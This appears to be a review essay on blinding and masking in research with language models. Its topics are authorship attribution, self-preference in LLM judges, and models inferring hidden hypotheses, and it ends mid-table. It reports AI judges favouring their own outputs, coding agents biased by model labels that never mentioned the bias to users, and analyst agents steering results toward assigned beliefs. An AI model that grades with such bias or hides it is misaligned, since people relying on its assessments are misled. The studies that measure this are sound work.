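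Changing the digits slightly hides exact values but not rare extremes. When Step-3.5-Flash bought shares in the chip maker SMIC under the real ticker, the model's output mentioned a 108% rise in 20 days. Few large companies' shares double in a month, and replacing the ticker with a code or starting the price at 100 doesn't change that figure. Extremes can also reveal other masked details. A stock on China's main board can't rise 15% in one day, so such a rise would rule out that board even if the researchers had hidden the board field. Ranking hides the size of an extreme, but standardising doesn't, because a value six standard deviations above the mean stays that far above it.

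Combinations of ordinary values can be just as distinctive. In an earlier paper with the same main title, *Elephants Never Forget* (2024), Bordt, Nori and Caruana argue that most tables have at least some columns, or relations between columns, that occur in few other places. When they asked GPT-3.5 to invent rows for a table of Californian housing, the correlations between columns in the invented rows closely matched those in the real data. Renaming and rescaling the columns preserves these correlations exactly, so a model that has learned them could in principle recognise the table. Removing the correlations would make the table harder to identify, but would also remove the relationships most analysts want to study.

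## Identifying the author of an unlabelled text

Researchers often have one language model grade the answers of several others. They usually hide which model wrote each answer, but the text still shows that model's typical wording and layout. In the sample studied in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (Sun, Yin and colleagues, 2025), ChatGPT often began with "certainly" and put key points in bold, while Claude tended to use phrases such as "based on the text" and plain bullet points.

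### What a trained classifier can tell

Sun and colleagues gave the same kind of prompts to five chat models and trained a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, on 10,000 answers from each. On new answers, it identified the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. They then retrained it on altered answers to find out which features made the models identifiable.

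| What the classifier received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The full answer | 97.1% |
| The words, without punctuation or formatting | 95.1% |
| The same words in random order | 88.9% |
| The formatting alone, with "xxx" in place of the text | 73.1% |
| The letters in random order | 39.1% |

Shuffling the words left the classifier with only each model's word frequencies. Even common words helped, since Claude used "the", "and" and "of" less often than the other four models. Formatting alone identifies most answers. Converting every answer to plain text would remove it, but the words would identify nearly as many. A classifier trained on another model's paraphrases still scored 91.4%, and one trained on one-paragraph summaries scored 58.1%, so the models must also differ in what they include.

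Layout may matter more than content in identifying which AI system wrote an answer. Żatuchin (2026), in *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations*, trained a classifier to tell which of five AI systems wrote an answer about gifts, companies or brands from its first 800 characters. Its accuracy was 97.84%, and 97.72% with brand names and other capitalised words masked. With only 24 measurements of formatting as input, accuracy was 95.79%. Always naming the most common system would have been right 31.5% of the time.

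Such scores can also reflect how researchers collected the answers. When Żatuchin tested the classifier on answers collected with web search switched on, it attributed none of Grok's 120 answers to Grok. Accuracy can also fall when models are updated. In *Who's Behind the Text?*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) retrained Sun and colleagues' classifier on five model families. It scored 99.56% on familiar material, 95.04% on new kinds of text and 71.98% on later versions of the models. On new kinds of text from later versions, it scored 65.27%, and the researchers' own method scored 74.27%. Chance was 20%, so a classifier can still identify many texts, though far from all, by model versions missing from its training data.

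### Whether a judge can tell without training

A judge usually gets no labelled examples of each model's writing, and evidence from 2025 suggested that it could not use these clues without them. *Know Thyself?* (2025) reports that models did little better than chance when asked which of ten models had written a text. When asked whether a text was their own, most of them almost always answered "no".

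A later study of computer code shows how easily a test can create the appearance of self-recognition. In *Style, Not Self*, Barkhordar and Thapa (2026) had models write short Python programs and then asked each model which of two programs was its own. GPT-5 chose correctly 81.9% of the time when the other program was by Grok 4 Fast. But always choosing the longer program would have been right 97.5% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 83.9% against DeepSeek's programs, which were usually shorter than its own, and only 31.5% against GPT-5's, which were usually longer. Across 14 such pairings, a model's accuracy correlated at 0.93 with how often its own program was the longer one.

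When the models saw one program at a time, they could not compare lengths. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on their own programs and on other models' programs, was 49% to 58%, where chance is 50%. Barkhordar and Thapa also found a flaw in an early version of another test, which asked judges to match two named models to two programs. The prompt listed the names in the same order as the programs, and most judges scored 86% to 99% from the order alone.

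St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, found that models similarly tended to claim as their own whichever prose or code they considered better. A strong model therefore appeared to recognise its own writing when its rival was weak, but scored below chance when its rival was stronger. This helps explain why earlier studies disagreed. Differences in format also contributed, because models did better with pairs of texts than with single texts. When the researchers used the trend in the data to estimate scores against an equally strong rival, the estimates for most models were somewhat above chance, so some models probably do recognise their own writing.

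Newer models are much better at naming the company whose model wrote a text. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) covers stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 companies. Without examples or a list of candidates, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon named the right company for 98% of the texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models.

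For the other eight companies, accuracy was at most 35%. Models usually mistook the Chinese model Kimi K3 for Claude, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 models for GPT. A judge that favours text it attributes to Claude might therefore also favour text from Kimi.

Several differences could explain why these scores are so much higher than those for code. The models are newer, and naming a company is easier than telling one version from another. The prompt also asked for detailed observations and reasoning before the answer, whereas Barkhordar and Thapa asked for a single word. A judge that only has to give a grade may not reason this way.

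### Models that assess each other's political analysis

Some systems have several models analyse the same material and assess each other's work. *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?* (Dietrich, 2026) examines one that rates the credibility of political statements. The concern was that a model might judge a peer too leniently if it recognised it. Four models received the same instructions and analysed 55 statements, such as a claim that higher corporate taxes slow growth. Dietrich removed the models' identities from the prompts and tested whether other readers could work out which model had written each analysis.

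| Reader | Result |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.3, no examples | About 24% correct |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, no examples | 70.4% correct |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, 40 labelled examples | 99.6% correct |
| Small trained classifier, 24 new statements | F1 score of 0.978 |

Llama and Claude chose among four models, so Llama's score is no better than chance. The classifier had a harder task, because it also had to recognise when none of the four had written a text.

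Claude identified 96.9% of Gemini's analyses, 79.1% of its own, 62.2% of GPT-5.2's and 43.6% of Mistral Large's. Dietrich suggests that Claude may recognise itself, because it scored higher on its own analyses than on GPT-5.2's or Mistral Large's. But it scored higher still on Gemini's, so self-recognition isn't needed to explain the result. Some models have more obvious habits than others. GPT-5.2, for instance, kept using the phrase "not verifiable as stated".

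The jump from 70.4% to 99.6% shows how much labelled examples help, and a judge could come across some by accident. Dietrich notes that Gemini models sometimes mention that Google trained them. If each model keeps the same code throughout, a judge that sees one such remark can identify all of that model's answers.

### Self-preference and its possible causes

*Self-preference* means that a judge scores its own output too high. A high score alone does not show this, because the judge's output may be the best.

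A language model judging texts may favour its own because it recognises them, or because they are familiar, meaning that it can easily predict each next word (low *perplexity*). A mask has to hide who wrote the text to prevent bias from recognition, but bias from familiarity could remain even when tests show that the judge cannot name the author.

There is some evidence for both recognition and familiarity. When St. Amand and colleagues trained three models to recognise their own text, the models also came to prefer it more, typically by 25 percentage points in comparisons of two texts. But this training repeatedly rewarded the models for picking their own text, which may have taught them to favour it directly. As evidence for familiarity, *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports that models were more certain about the next word after their own text than after other models' text, even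 when every model wrote as a pirate or a scientist. A judge could respond to that difference without knowing whose text it was reading.

Two other causes would look the same in the data. A model judging its own answer may apply the same standards it used to write it. If those standards favour long lists of precautions in medical answers, it will write such lists and reward them. It may also repeat its errors, so a model that gets the requirements wrong when writing a program may get them wrong again when checking it.

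A judge's uncertainty can also look like favouritism towards its own answers. To check for this, *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) takes cases where a judge wrongly prefers its own incorrect answer, replaces that answer with another model's incorrect one, and asks the judge again. If the judge prefers the substitute just as often, the questions were probably too hard for it. In repeats of four well-known studies, such uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and half of the experiments lost statistical significance.

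### Why the 2026 studies disagree

Three studies from 2026 measured self-preference with names hidden and reached different conclusions.

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, used 620 questions that practising doctors had asked. Eight models answered every question, and each then ranked all eight answers without seeing who had written them. The researchers calculated

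self-preference = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the judge that wrote the answer

Self-preference is how many places higher a judge ranks its own answer than the other judges do on average. For example, if the other judges place an answer fifth on average and the judge that wrote it places it third, the result is 2. All eight judges favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places. GPT-5.6 Sol did so by 2.94 places and Qwen 3.8 27B by 0.32. Removing the scoring criteria made little difference.

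Every judge ranked the same answers, so a model could not appear biased just because it wrote well. But the comparison cannot show that the author's ranking was wrong and the other seven were right. Doctors had not finished reviewing the answers, and each judge may have applied the same standards it used when writing.

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models each choose 20 story elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences in each of 30 rounds. The models then scored the selections from 1 to 7. No model had written any of the sentences, so the selections did not contain any model's writing style. A simple program could still match 50.7% of the selections to the model that made them, compared with 10% by chance.

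Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores than other models' selections. But some models made selections that nearly every judge scored highly. After adjusting for this and for how strict each judge was, Chae and colleagues found a self-preference of 0.18 points. It fell to 0.003 when they left out two judges that gave almost everything similar scores. They also found no significant self-preference on average when they kept all ten judges but let the effect differ between them. However, the effect varied widely between judges, so some may have favoured their own selections while others marked theirs down.

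*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) measured how often a model acting as judge wrongly passed outputs that had failed criteria a computer can check, such as whether a program passes a test. It compared each judge's rate for its own outputs with its rate for outputs by unrelated models. On programming tasks, GPT-5's rate was 20 times as high for its own outputs and Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 1.8 times as high, while one Qwen model showed no self-preference.

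Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference rose with a judge's ability to recognise its own output, and was less closely related to perplexity. This suggests recognition is a better explanation than familiarity, but repeated errors could also contribute. The researchers tried to rule out difficulty as a cause by grouping programs by how many mistakes all the judges made on them. GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups, but this grouping cannot control for a misunderstanding that only GPT-5 has. Another test used simple rules as criteria, such as a ban on commas, which leave less room for misunderstanding. Only two of the 12 judges showed a clear self-preference in that test, and both effects were much smaller.

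| Study | What a judge saw | What it did | Self-preference with names hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ansari and colleagues | Eight medical answers together | Ranked them | 1.22 places on average |
| Chae and colleagues | One selection of story elements | Scored it from 1 to 7 | None on average after adjustment |
| Pombal and colleagues | One output and one criterion | Passed or failed it | From none to a 20-fold difference on code |

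Chae and colleagues controlled for quality, as did Ansari and colleagues, by comparing a judge's opinion of an item with other judges' opinions of the same item. Their results more likely differ because of the material. The medical answers were full of each model's wording and formatting, which Chae and colleagues had removed from their own material. Barkhordar and Thapa's results fit this explanation. Claude Haiku's preference for its own programs disappeared when the researchers removed comments and renamed variables.

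Seeing the answers together probably matters too. Pombal and colleagues found much stronger self-preference when judges compared two outputs than when they assessed one at a time.

Rankings can also make a small bias look large. The medical judges also gave every answer scores from 0 to 5. When the published results are averaged across all eight judges to cancel out differences in strictness, a judge's own answers get a bonus of only about 0.17 points. But the average scores of the models in second to sixth place spanned just 0.25 points, so that bonus could move an answer up two or three places.

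The three studies also used different judges. GPT models showed the strongest self-preference in both the medical and the programming tests, so a study's average depends partly on which models it includes. A researcher choosing a judge can learn more from each model's own result than from the average.

### When the judge sees a label

Chae and colleagues also tested the effect of telling a judge who made a selection. They described some selections as the judge's "own selection" and others as the work of "another language model", whether or not this was true. For each judge, they used selections that it had scored about equally without labels.

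| Actual source | Average score when labelled as the judge's own | Average score when labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label changed the score by about 0.4 points, while the actual source made almost no difference. All ten judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own. The "own" label raised scores relative to unlabelled selections, and the "another" label lowered them.

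By contrast, when Ansari and colleagues showed the judges the real model names for 200 questions, self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. The kind of label may explain the difference. "Your own selection" is unambiguous, but a judge may not know that "GPT-5.6 Sol" refers to itself, since most of its training text was written before its release. Names also carry reputations. If the medical judges were already responding to style, a correct name would have added little information.

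In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) tested labels in a more realistic task. They gave AI coding agents a file with ten questions and four answers to each, and asked them to pick the best answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 had written all the answers, but a column in the file randomly attributed them to four older models. An unbiased grader would choose each label 25% of the time.

The graders, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, both favoured answers labelled as coming from more capable models. This could be a shortcut, since better models usually give better answers. They also somewhat preferred their own companies' labels. On mathematical proofs, Claude Code chose answers labelled Claude Opus 3 37% of the time and those labelled GPT-4o 26% of the time. Codex preferred the GPT-4o label on general questions but not on the proofs. When the researchers asked the models to rate the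 four older models' abilities, the ratings did not match these preferences, so reputation alone probably doesn't explain them.

Betley and colleagues checked 1,000 runs and found that neither agent mentioned the labels or possible bias to the user. They did not check the agents' private reasoning in this test. Telling the agents to load only the columns appropriate for a fair assessment removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex. Telling them to load only the question and answer columns removed it in both. Deleting the label column before grading would be safer, because it doesn't depend on the agent following an instruction.

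### Hidden human authors

Scientific journals and conferences commonly hide reviewers' names from a paper's authors. Desai and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5.2 about 15,000 anonymous reviews from ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference, and asked who had written each one. It named the right person for 55% of them, with no web search or list of candidates. The reviews and their authors' names had never been public, so the model could not have memorised the answers. It also identified the reviewer for 78% of reviews from the journal *Nature*, and at least one author for 46% of research preprints. Both sets came out after its training cutoff.

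These rates are far higher than those in Zhang and Zhang's test with journalists, which used an older model. Writing style is only part of the reason. A review also reveals its author's specialism, and may recommend papers that a particular researcher would know or want cited. Rewording the review would leave those clues in place.

As with companies, fame makes identification much easier. Claude Opus 5.5 named the author of 92% of stories by writers it had separately rated as very familiar, 20% of those by writers it rated as moderately familiar, and none of 91 stories by unknown writers. Researchers can therefore roughly estimate the risk by asking a model to rate its familiarity with each author before showing it any text.

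A probe should also give the model enough time to reason. On comments by Reddit users whom Fable 5.2 rated as a little familiar, its accuracy rose from 8% at the lowest reasoning effort to 38% at the highest. For very familiar users, it rose only from 88% to 89%. A quick probe would therefore underestimate the risk mainly for people with a modest public record.

Desai and colleagues did not test whether identifying the author changed a judge's opinion of the text, but the experiments with labels suggest that it could. Political scientists who remove party names from manifestos before a model rates them probably face the same problem, especially with large parties, whose slogans and policies are widely published.

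## Guessing the hypothesis of a study

Researchers can leave their hypothesis out of a prompt, but a model may still guess it from the design of the study. For example, if a prompt asks two players how to split ten dollars, a model can easily guess that the researchers are studying fairness. The problem affects models that take part in experiments and models that analyse the data.

### Demand characteristics

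Psychologists call cues that reveal what the experimenter expects *demand characteristics*. A participant who notices these cues may act as expected, and the experimenter may mistake this for the effect under study. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), an audit of social simulations that use language models, gives the example of a 1959 hypnosis study in which the psychologist Martin Orne found the effect he was studying only among participants who could say what the experimenter expected.

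Language models are especially likely to guess a study's hypothesis, because their training data describe the classic experiments and their results. Human participants can have the same problem. *The PIMMUR Principles* cites a 1991 study in which economics students were more likely to reach the outcomes that theory predicts in coordination games.

A model's human-like behaviour in an experiment is hard to interpret when the model already knows about the experiment. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, participants say which of three lines matches another after several actors have given the same wrong answer. About a third of participants go along with the group. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) gives three reasons why a model might do the same. It may be susceptible to social pressure, it may recognise the experiment and act as a participant is supposed to, or it may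 reproduce the published results.

### How often models recognise an experiment

*The PIMMUR Principles* sets out six requirements for simulations in which language models stand in for groups of people. One is the models' *unawareness* of the hypothesis, the design and how the researchers will evaluate the results.

To test this, the researchers collected 576 studies from 350 papers and showed the available prompts to six models released in 2026. Each model had to name the social phenomenon under study and describe how it works, and three language models judged the answers. The six models were right 65.2% of the time on average, ranging from 60.4% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 72.0% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. The rate depended heavily on the topic.

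| Topic of the study | Correctly recognised |
|---|---|
| Ultimatum and dictator games, about dividing money | 95% |
| Public goods and shared resources | 91% |
| Conformity and peer influence | 84% |
| Opinion change | 66% |
| Negotiation | 54% |
| Crowd movement | 8% |

The crowd-movement figure comes from at most ten studies. The general pattern is still plausible, because textbooks describe the ultimatum game in nearly the same form each time, while a simulated crowd could serve many purposes.

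The audit gives no chance baseline, but a model that always guessed opinion change, the most common of the 28 topics, would be right about 10% of the time (57 of 576 studies), even with lenient scoring. Guessing popular topics therefore can't explain the 65.2%.

However, the six models judged that about half of the prompts steered participants towards the expected result, so this rate does not apply to prompts in which researchers tried to hide the hypothesis. For example, a simulation of fake news told the models that people often show confirmation bias and that the models should show it too, so they could recognise the hypothesis without guessing.

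The probe's wording also helped. It told each model to forget its previous instructions, asked whether those instructions replicated a social experiment, and asked for the phenomenon "that the user is studying on you". A model playing a role may never consider these questions. The rate therefore measures how often models can infer the hypothesis when asked. They may infer it less often unprompted, just as GPT-5 linked people across tables far less often when nobody asked it to.

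In an earlier pilot with older models, such as GPT-4o, the rate was 50.8%. *The PIMMUR Principles* attributes the increase to more capable models. This is probably part of the explanation, but the pilot covered only 39 papers, so the difference may also reflect the choice of studies.

### Whether models act on what they recognise

Two groups of researchers have argued over this question in the case of a simple game, in which two players each pick a letter and both gain 100 points if the letters match or lose 50 if they don't. When groups of models played repeatedly with changing partners, the models in a group settled on the same letter, although none had information about the group as a whole. The original researchers concluded that social conventions had emerged spontaneously.

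*Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (Barrie and Törnberg, 2025) reports showing 14 models the rules of a game and asking what the rules resembled. Most models identified a coordination game and correctly said that the best move after a match was to repeat it. Fewer predicted that everyone would settle on one choice. Barrie and Törnberg argue that the models may have been reproducing training data about such games. They also doubt that disguising the wording would prevent this, because a model can recognise the structure, as models did with renamed planning problems.

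The original researchers, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), replied in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* that recognising a game does not prove that a model uses information about that game from its training data. They asked several models whether they were facing one player or a whole population, and every answer was one player. If the models had stuck to their first successful letter, different pairs would have settled on different letters and the group would never have agreed. A small minority that always chose another letter could also overturn an established convention, so the models were responding to their partners' choices.

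The reply is convincing about this game, partly because of how the researchers chose it. A reader of the literature can learn that players tend to agree, but not which letter they will choose. Flint Ashery and colleagues concede that the ultimatum game is different. In informal tests in early 2024, most models' answers cited the existing literature as the basis for their choices.

*The PIMMUR Principles* provides some evidence that recognition can change behaviour. An earlier study tested Heider's balance theory, which includes the idea that the enemy of my enemy is my friend. Its prompts told each model who liked whom among three individuals, then asked whether its new opinion of one of them would be positive or negative. In a repeat of this experiment with Llama 3 70B, 60.7% of the groups became balanced. When the models had to infer the relationships from conversation and describe their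 opinions freely, the figure fell to 34.4%.

The audit attributes most of this drop to unawareness. But the new design also withheld the relationships, and a model can't easily take sides without information about who its friend's enemies are. The models' reasoning with the original prompts is better evidence for the audit's explanation, because it often cited Heider's theory in deciding how to treat the others.

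### Five classic effects, with and without the name

Bose tested the effect of telling a model which experiment it was taking part in. In the *named* condition, the prompt named the experiment, for example as a replication of Asch's. In the *blind* condition, the prompt presented the same task as a routine exercise with no psychological terms. Bose ran each experiment in its textbook form and in a version with invented content, such as strings of symbols instead of lines, and released data from 41,904 trials.

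The table gives results for gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, on the textbook versions unless stated otherwise.

| Effect | Typical human result | Blind | Named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity: following a wrong majority | 37% | 0% | 83% |
| Framing: choosing a sure option more often when it is described as a gain than as a loss | 50 points | 2 points | 62 points |
| Anchoring: estimates drawn towards a number shown beforehand (0 = no effect, 1 = fully) | 0.49 | 0 | 0 |
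| Anchoring, with invented quantities | No comparison | 0.95 | 1.01 |
| Sunk cost: continuing a poor project because of money already spent | 35 points | 0 | 0 |

Conformity and framing effects appeared only when the prompt named the experiment. In the conformity test, gpt-oss-120B sometimes stated the right answer and then gave the group's answer, so in those cases it had not misjudged the lines. Two Llama models almost never conformed, whether or not the prompt named the experiment.

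Anchoring did not depend on the name. The model ignored the anchor when it could answer without it and largely repeated the anchor when the quantity was invented. This may not be a bias, because the anchor was then the only information available. The model never showed a meaningful sunk cost effect.

In the fifth experiment, the model was asked to divide points between its own group and another, to see if it favoured its own. The main result was that it often refused. Naming the experiment raised the refusal rate from 14% to 24% for the textbook groups but lowered it from 19% to 10% for groups assigned by a coin toss. Different shares of the answers are therefore missing in each condition, which makes comparisons of favouritism between them unreliable.

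The invented versions show that the model was not just repeating published results. With the experiment named, conformity fell from 83% to 39% on the invented task, but the framing effect grew from 62 to 79 points. A model that had only memorised the published framing result should have shown a weaker effect on new material. It may instead have learned what result to expect from a framing experiment, although Bose used only one scenario of each kind.

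The prompt supplied the experiment's name, so the study did not measure recognition, despite its title. A model told that it is in a conformity experiment may take this as a request to conform. Bose suggests two further tests but has not run them. One would check whether cues in the task are enough without a name, and the other would give the wrong name, such as "anchoring" in a conformity task.

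In the blind trials, Asch's famous set-up was not enough by itself to make these models conform. gpt-oss-120B followed the majority in none of 120 trials, so its true rate was probably below about 3%. It either did not recognise the experiment or recognised it and still answered correctly. The models in the PIMMUR audit recognised 84% of conformity studies when asked. They were different models with different prompts, but the contrast suggests that a high recognition rate can overstate how often a model acts on what it recognises.

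### Data analysts with opposing beliefs

An analyst who knows the hypothesis can affect a result without inventing any data, because most datasets allow many reasonable analyses. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave AI agents the same data and question but prompts that expressed opposite beliefs. For one of the four questions, whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, some prompts expressed an anti-immigration view and others a pro-immigration view. All the agents were told to analyse the data rigorously.

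The researchers assigned each belief to 20 agents. Each agent ran ten rounds of ten analyses, then chose one of the 100 as its final result. The agents' conclusions tended to match their assigned beliefs. Each agent estimated how much support for welfare changes when immigrants' share of the population rises by one percentage point, and the two groups' estimates differed by 2.0 percentage points on average. Human research teams with opposing views had differed by 2.8 points on the same data, so the agents' gap was 72% as large. When the researchers shuffled the immigration figures to remove any real link with welfare support, the two groups' estimates still differed by 0.8 points.

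The full record of the analyses shows that the two groups got nearly the same results in the first round, then diverged as their beliefs affected how they used earlier results to decide what to try next. In one case, two agents found similar small negative associations. The anti-immigration agent treated this as a consistent finding, while the pro-immigration agent suspected differences between countries and added controls for them. The pro-immigration agents also more often measured immigration by new arrivals instead of the total number of immigrants, which tended to give more positive results. The final choice among the 100 analyses widened the gap further.

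Reviewers could not easily detect this from the finished reports. A separate AI reviewer found no major methodological error in 137 of the 160 final analyses across the four questions. Human experts also checked 40 analyses and passed 31 of them by majority vote. Each agent cost about $1.68 to run, so someone who wants a particular answer can afford to run many and report the most convenient result.

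Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, found a weaker effect of belief alone. They ran 4,946 analyses with four models on three datasets, and an AI auditor accepted 3,303 of them. Some prompts described the hypothesis as plausible or implausible, and the share of analyses that supported it differed modestly between the two. Other prompts told the agent to look for supporting evidence, in the most extreme case by trying analyses until one produced it. The share differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between the most sceptical prompt and the most extreme one.

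The studies' different designs may explain their different results. Miao and colleagues made every agent try 100 analyses and pick one, and beliefs had little effect in the first round. Bertran and colleagues did not require this, so a belief had fewer chances to influence the result. They also fixed the quantity to be estimated in advance. That is probably not the main reason, because Miao and colleagues found similar gaps when they did the same.

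Both studies show why an analyst's expectations matter, but the researchers told the agents the question and did not test whether an agent could guess a hidden hypothesis. Bertran and colleagues saw a related problem in pilot runs on a well-known dataset about football referees and skin colour, where some agents recalled the published findings instead of analysing the data.

### Hiding the question and hiding the favoured answer

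Suppose researchers give a model a table of patients with three columns, "treated", "age" and "recovery". Even if the prompt doesn't state a hypothesis, the obvious question is whether the treatment helps patients recover, allowing for age. The researchers could hide that question by renaming the columns X1, X2 and X3, but then the model might not know which column is the outcome or why age matters.

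Hiding the question can also lead a model to answer a different one. In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui and Toubia (2023) had models play customers deciding whether to buy 40 products at various prices. When the prompt gave only the current price, a higher price led GPT-4o mini to assume that competing products cost more and that the customer had paid more last time. Among about 1,000 real people, demand fell as the price rose, but among the simulated customers it first rose and then fell.

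Gui and Toubia then told several OpenAI models that the price had been drawn at random from a given range, which reduced the prediction error by between 1% and over 60%. Some of this improvement may have come from another change, because the new prompt also asked the model to be an expert on customers instead of a customer. Still, the prompt described the design without stating the result the researchers hoped for, and researchers can often reveal a study's question in the same way.

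Researchers could replace "treated" and "untreated" in the patient table with "Group A" and "Group B" and withhold the key from the model. The model can still infer that it should compare recovery between the two groups and adjust for age, but not which group the researchers want to do better. Physicists at KTeV similarly put a secret plus or minus sign in front of their result.

Replacing the group labels with codes may not keep a model blind once it sees the outcomes. Suppose 60 of 100 treated patients recovered and 48 of 100 untreated ones, a difference of 12 percentage points. A model might guess that the group with more recoveries received the treatment, since researchers usually hope that treatments work. If it then chose an age limit that widened the difference by 3 points, it would report a benefit of 15 points, as it might have done with the real labels.

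Swapping the labels can deal with this problem. The researchers run the analysis once with the true labels and once with "treated" and "untreated" exchanged. Suppose the true difference is 12 points and the model favours whichever group is labelled "treated" by 3. It reports +15 the first time and −9 the second. Reversing the swap turns −9 into +9, so the average is the correct 12, and half the gap between 15 and 9 is the bias. This works only if the model treats the labels as true and favours the "treated" group equally in both runs. If it responded to the disappointing result in the second run by adding 5 points instead of 3, the average would be 11.

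Other details can reveal the favoured answer even when the groups have codes. A column of doses that is zero throughout Group B shows which group went untreated, and the prompt may suggest what the researchers want. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) tested models on data with a known correct answer and found that their conclusions shifted when the prompt made a goal prominent, even if the prompt stated no belief. More capable models were more susceptible, possibly because they are better at picking up such cues. A request to analyse the table "for the launch of our new drug" could undo much of the benefit of coding the groups.

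When the data have no groups to swap, as with immigration, researchers can multiply the measure by either 1 or -1 without telling the model which. The model then can't tell from the sign of a result whether immigration raises or lowers support for welfare. But if most countries have few immigrants and a handful have many, the model could tell from the lopsided distribution whether the researchers had flipped the sign. Replacing the figures with ranks removes that clue, although a column for national income could still reveal the direction if richer countries tend to have more immigrants.

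## Why masked and unmasked answers differ

Suppose a model rates the outlook for Tarnwick Dairies at 55 out of 100 when it can see the company's name, and at 40 when the name is masked. The model may remember that Tarnwick's sales recovered after a recall, in which case the mask removed a bias. It may instead have learned years earlier that Tarnwick had plenty of cash, a sound reason for a higher rating, so the mask removed evidence. Or the name may have made no difference, and the model would have given two different ratings even if it had read the same text twice.

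Researchers can tell these explanations apart by repeating their runs and by comparing data from before and after the model's knowledge cutoff.

| Cause of the difference | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff | Two runs on the same text |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model remembers the outcome | Names improve forecasts | Names make no difference | Agree |
| The mask removes evidence | Names improve forecasts | Names improve forecasts | Agree |
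| Knowledge of the company misleads the model | Names make forecasts worse | Names may still make forecasts worse | Agree |
| Answers vary at random | Names make no difference on average | Names make no difference on average | Differ as much as masked and unmasked runs do |

Several causes can operate at once, so few experiments match a single row.

### Epistemic blinding and repeated runs

Cuccarese calls the comparison of masked and unmasked answers *epistemic blinding*. The analyst replaces names with consistent codes, rescales or removes other columns that could reveal the names, and shuffles the rows. The same model ranks the masked and unmasked tables in separate sessions, and the analyst compares the rankings and the model's reasons for them. Cuccarese claims that the comparison shows how much the model relied on its training, not that the masked ranking is more accurate.

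In the test on four cancers, masking changed an average of 16% of Claude's top 20 drug targets. The masked and unmasked lists shared 90% of their genes for leukaemia and for colorectal cancer, 80% for pancreatic cancer and 75% for glioblastoma, a brain cancer. Both sets of lists included all 11 known targets of approved drugs, so masking removed no evidence that the model needed to find them. But because both scores were perfect, the test could not have shown that names help.

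Famous genes tended to rank higher when the model could see their names. In glioblastoma, PTEN rose from 15th to 3rd, and the model called it "the defining PI3K/AKT pathway tumor suppressor", a description that was not in the data. DPP8, which had the strongest combined signal in that table, fell from 3rd to 9th. KRAS rose from 5th to 1st, which may understate the effect of its name, because the masked row still gave a mutation frequency, 42.1%, that could have identified the gene.

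Cuccarese ran each cancer test only once per condition, so it is unclear how much of the 16% change came from the names. Two runs with the same labels might also disagree about a few genes. Cuccarese suggests that the lists differed most for glioblastoma because the data were weak and the model filled the gaps from memory. But small random changes will also reorder genes more when many of them have similar data.

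A second test asked the model to pick the 20 best-value shares from about 500 large American companies. Cuccarese ran it with five random seeds and compared a masked list with an unmasked one for each. The lists shared 13 of 20 companies on average, so 35% of the picks changed. The overlap was always between 12 and 14, but that range doesn't show how much two unmasked lists would differ from each other. If two runs with the same labels typically share 16 companies, four of the seven changes would have happened without masking, and if they share only 13, the names had no visible effect. Sending every prompt twice would have measured this variation, but Cuccarese reports no such comparison.

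Some shares repeatedly moved in the same direction. Two health insurers, ELV and CI, rose in four of the five runs when the model could see their tickers. But if the names had no effect and each share were equally likely to rise or fall, a given share would still rise in at least four of five runs 19% of the time (6/32), so a few such cases among dozens of shares are unsurprising. The model's stated reasons, such as the one for PTEN, are better evidence that it used the names.

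A model's temperature controls how randomly it picks words, and researchers can reduce random variation in its answers by setting the temperature to zero. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2025) notes that answers can still vary slightly when a computer processes many prompts at once, although the effect was negligible in its tests. Switching models has a much larger effect. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (Boustanifar and Mansouri, 2026), seven models scored 1,946 earnings calls on 13 measures, such as sentiment and political risk. The average rank correlation between pairs of models was only 0.52, so the masked and unmasked answers need to come from the same version of the same model.

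### Look-ahead bias and distraction

*Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models* (Sarkar and Vafa, 2024) tests for look-ahead bias with events that nobody should have been able to predict from the information available at the time. A model that predicts them must be using later information. Sarkar and Vafa found signs of this when models predicted companies' risks from earnings calls and election winners from candidates' biographies.

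General knowledge of a company can also make a model's forecasts worse by interfering with its reading of the text, which Glasserman and Lin call the *distraction effect*. Their example is a headline that Google will report its third-quarter 2019 earnings the next day, which is neither good nor bad news. If the model has learned that the results were poor, it might label the headline bad, which is look-ahead bias. If it has learned only that Google generally did well in 2019, it might label the headline good, which is distraction.

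A 2023 trading test with GPT-3.5 simulated buying shares after good news and betting against them after bad news. It measured average daily returns in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point).

| Headlines | Period | With names | Masked |
|---|---|---|---|
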